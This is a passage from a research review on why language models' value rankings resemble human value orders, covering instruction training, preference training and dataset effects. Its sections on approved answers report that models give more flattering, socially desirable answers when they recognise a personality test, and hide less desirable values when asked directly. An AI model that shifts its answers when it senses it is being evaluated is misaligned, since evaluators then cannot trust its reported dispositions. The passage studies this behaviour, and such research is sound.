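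Other comparisons also find changes that differ between model families. Zhang and colleagues compared base and instruction-trained versions of Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on their World Values Survey measure. Instruction training made each model's answers less varied and shifted their average. In the earlier Llama models the shift pointed well away from the human average, while in the Qwen family it pointed almost straight towards it. The doubts about how the study labelled its questions apply here too.

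*Whose Norms?* (2026) examines whether models favour a culture's norms or an individual's preferences, roughly the contrast between conformity and self-direction. Instruction training shifted Llama most strongly towards allowing personal preferences and Qwen slightly in the same direction, but it shifted DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norms. In *DailyDilemmas* (2024), the source of one of the STONIC test banks, the instruction-trained Llama 3 70B favoured positive emotions such as joy and optimism more than its base version did. The two versions hardly differed on the cultural dimensions of the World Values Survey.

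### Why the training data matter

The effect of instruction training may depend on the examples, which would explain these mixed results. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two public datasets and followed their stances on topics such as immigration. WildChat contains real conversations between users and chatbots, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks with answers. Training on WildChat raised the probability that Llama 3 3B would give a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the model reached that level within the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and of a supportive answer by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to stay neutral.

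After this stage, in which a model imitates example answers, developers usually add preference training, in which it learns to favour answers that judges preferred. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training rarely changed the stances a model had learned from the examples. In standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, so the model had little to learn from the difference. When the researchers built a dataset with a clear contrast in values, preference training did change the stances. A stance on immigration is an attitude and not a value priority, but the result suggests that any resemblance produced by training comes more from the example answers than from the judges' taste for kindness and tolerance.

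The training account also has to explain why models exaggerate the human order. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, describe a process that could do this. They took survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, such as Democrats and Republicans, and trained three base models on examples that mixed the two groups' answers in proportions from 0% to 100%. They then measured how often the model gave the first group's answer:

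agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

If 70% of the examples reflected group 1 and the model copied that mixture, its agreement with group 1 would be 0.7. On questions covered in training, agreement with the majority group exceeded that group's share of the examples when the model answered directly. This held for every model and every sequence of training methods. Letting the model reason first mostly removed the exaggeration. On questions not covered in training, answers still shifted towards the majority, but by less.

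Something similar could happen with values. If example answers favour tolerance over status a little more than people do, training could widen the gap, leaving universalism above the human level and power below it. The experimenters did not measure Schwartz's values, so this is an analogy.

Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the output of their trained models. The smaller models picked up the same leaning even when that output contained no opinion questions. This makes it harder to tell whether the resemblance comes from human text or from instruction training. Web text now includes many chatbot answers, so a recent base model could have picked up the human order from earlier models that had instruction training. A base model from before chatbots became common would be a cleaner test.

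### Approved answers

Personality research supports the approval account. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that many models shift their answers towards traits that people admire. The researchers found this by varying how many questions a model received. A long list of questions is easier to recognize as a personality test than a single question. If the answers become more flattering as the list grows, the model is probably reacting to being tested as well as to the questions.

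In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how far models shift their answers when trying to make a good impression. Nine models each played 50 invented people with known personalities, responding to 60 statements once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The researchers measured the size of the shift for each trait by dividing the average difference between the two conditions by the standard deviation of the differences. With ordinary rating scales, the shifts were consistently large.

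The researchers then put the same statements into 30 pairs. The statements in each pair were about equally flattering, and the model had to choose the one that described the person better. The shift became much smaller, and the answers still largely matched the invented personalities. The models can evidently identify which answers make a good impression. But the researchers had told them to make one, so the experiment doesn't show how much models favor flattering answers without that instruction.

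There is less evidence about values themselves. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes a study in which models didn't express less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but did in response to indirect prompts. The STONIC rankings only partly fit this finding. As the approval account predicts, the order was less human-like in the other formats than on the questionnaire. But the less desirable values mostly didn't rank higher outside the questionnaire. Hedonism ranked lower in free answers than on the questionnaire, and power came last in both.

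A fairer test would ask the same questions without the signs of a test, for example by asking one item at a time in the middle of an unrelated conversation. Okada and colleagues' matched pairs would be harder to adapt to values. A pair that set power against benevolence would need an unusually attractive description of power or a dull one of kindness, and the model might then respond to the wording rather than the values.

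### What researchers have attributed the order to

Rozen and colleagues say that models may have learned their value profiles from text or from later training, and they propose examining the training sources and testing the model at several points during training. Han and colleagues think instruction and safety training probably explain the high scores for benevolence, security and self-direction, but they did not test this. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training text and the reward signals both contribute.

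The resemblance seems most likely to come from a mixture of sources. A model could learn from text what people value and approve of, instruction training could make it answer as an agreeable assistant, and a questionnaire could bring out the most agreeable version of that assistant. The evidence is strongest that base models already have some value preferences and that training examples can change a model's stances. How much each source contributes to the order of the ten values is unknown.

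### Why the human explanation does not carry over

Schwartz and Bardi explain the human order by what groups need to survive. That explanation can't apply directly to a language model. No family or community raised it, no group depends on its cooperation the way a household depends on its members, and it doesn't need personal satisfaction to keep contributing. But the people who wrote its training text and judged its answers did grow up in families and communities, so the model could have inherited their order without facing the pressures that produced it.

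Developers also put pressure on a model's values, since users will abandon a rude or domineering chatbot. But in Schwartz and Bardi's account, people rank benevolence above universalism because they have a close circle of their own, which a chatbot lacks. This might be why some models, such as GPT-4 in Rozen and colleagues' data, rank universalism first, though nobody has tested the idea.

An inherited order may also be easier to change. If the functional account is right, a human group that stopped caring about cooperation would suffer, and its members would have reason to teach their children to value it. A model's answers are under no comparable pressure to stay the same. Liu and colleagues changed only the mixture of training examples and produced versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democratic majority answers ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.
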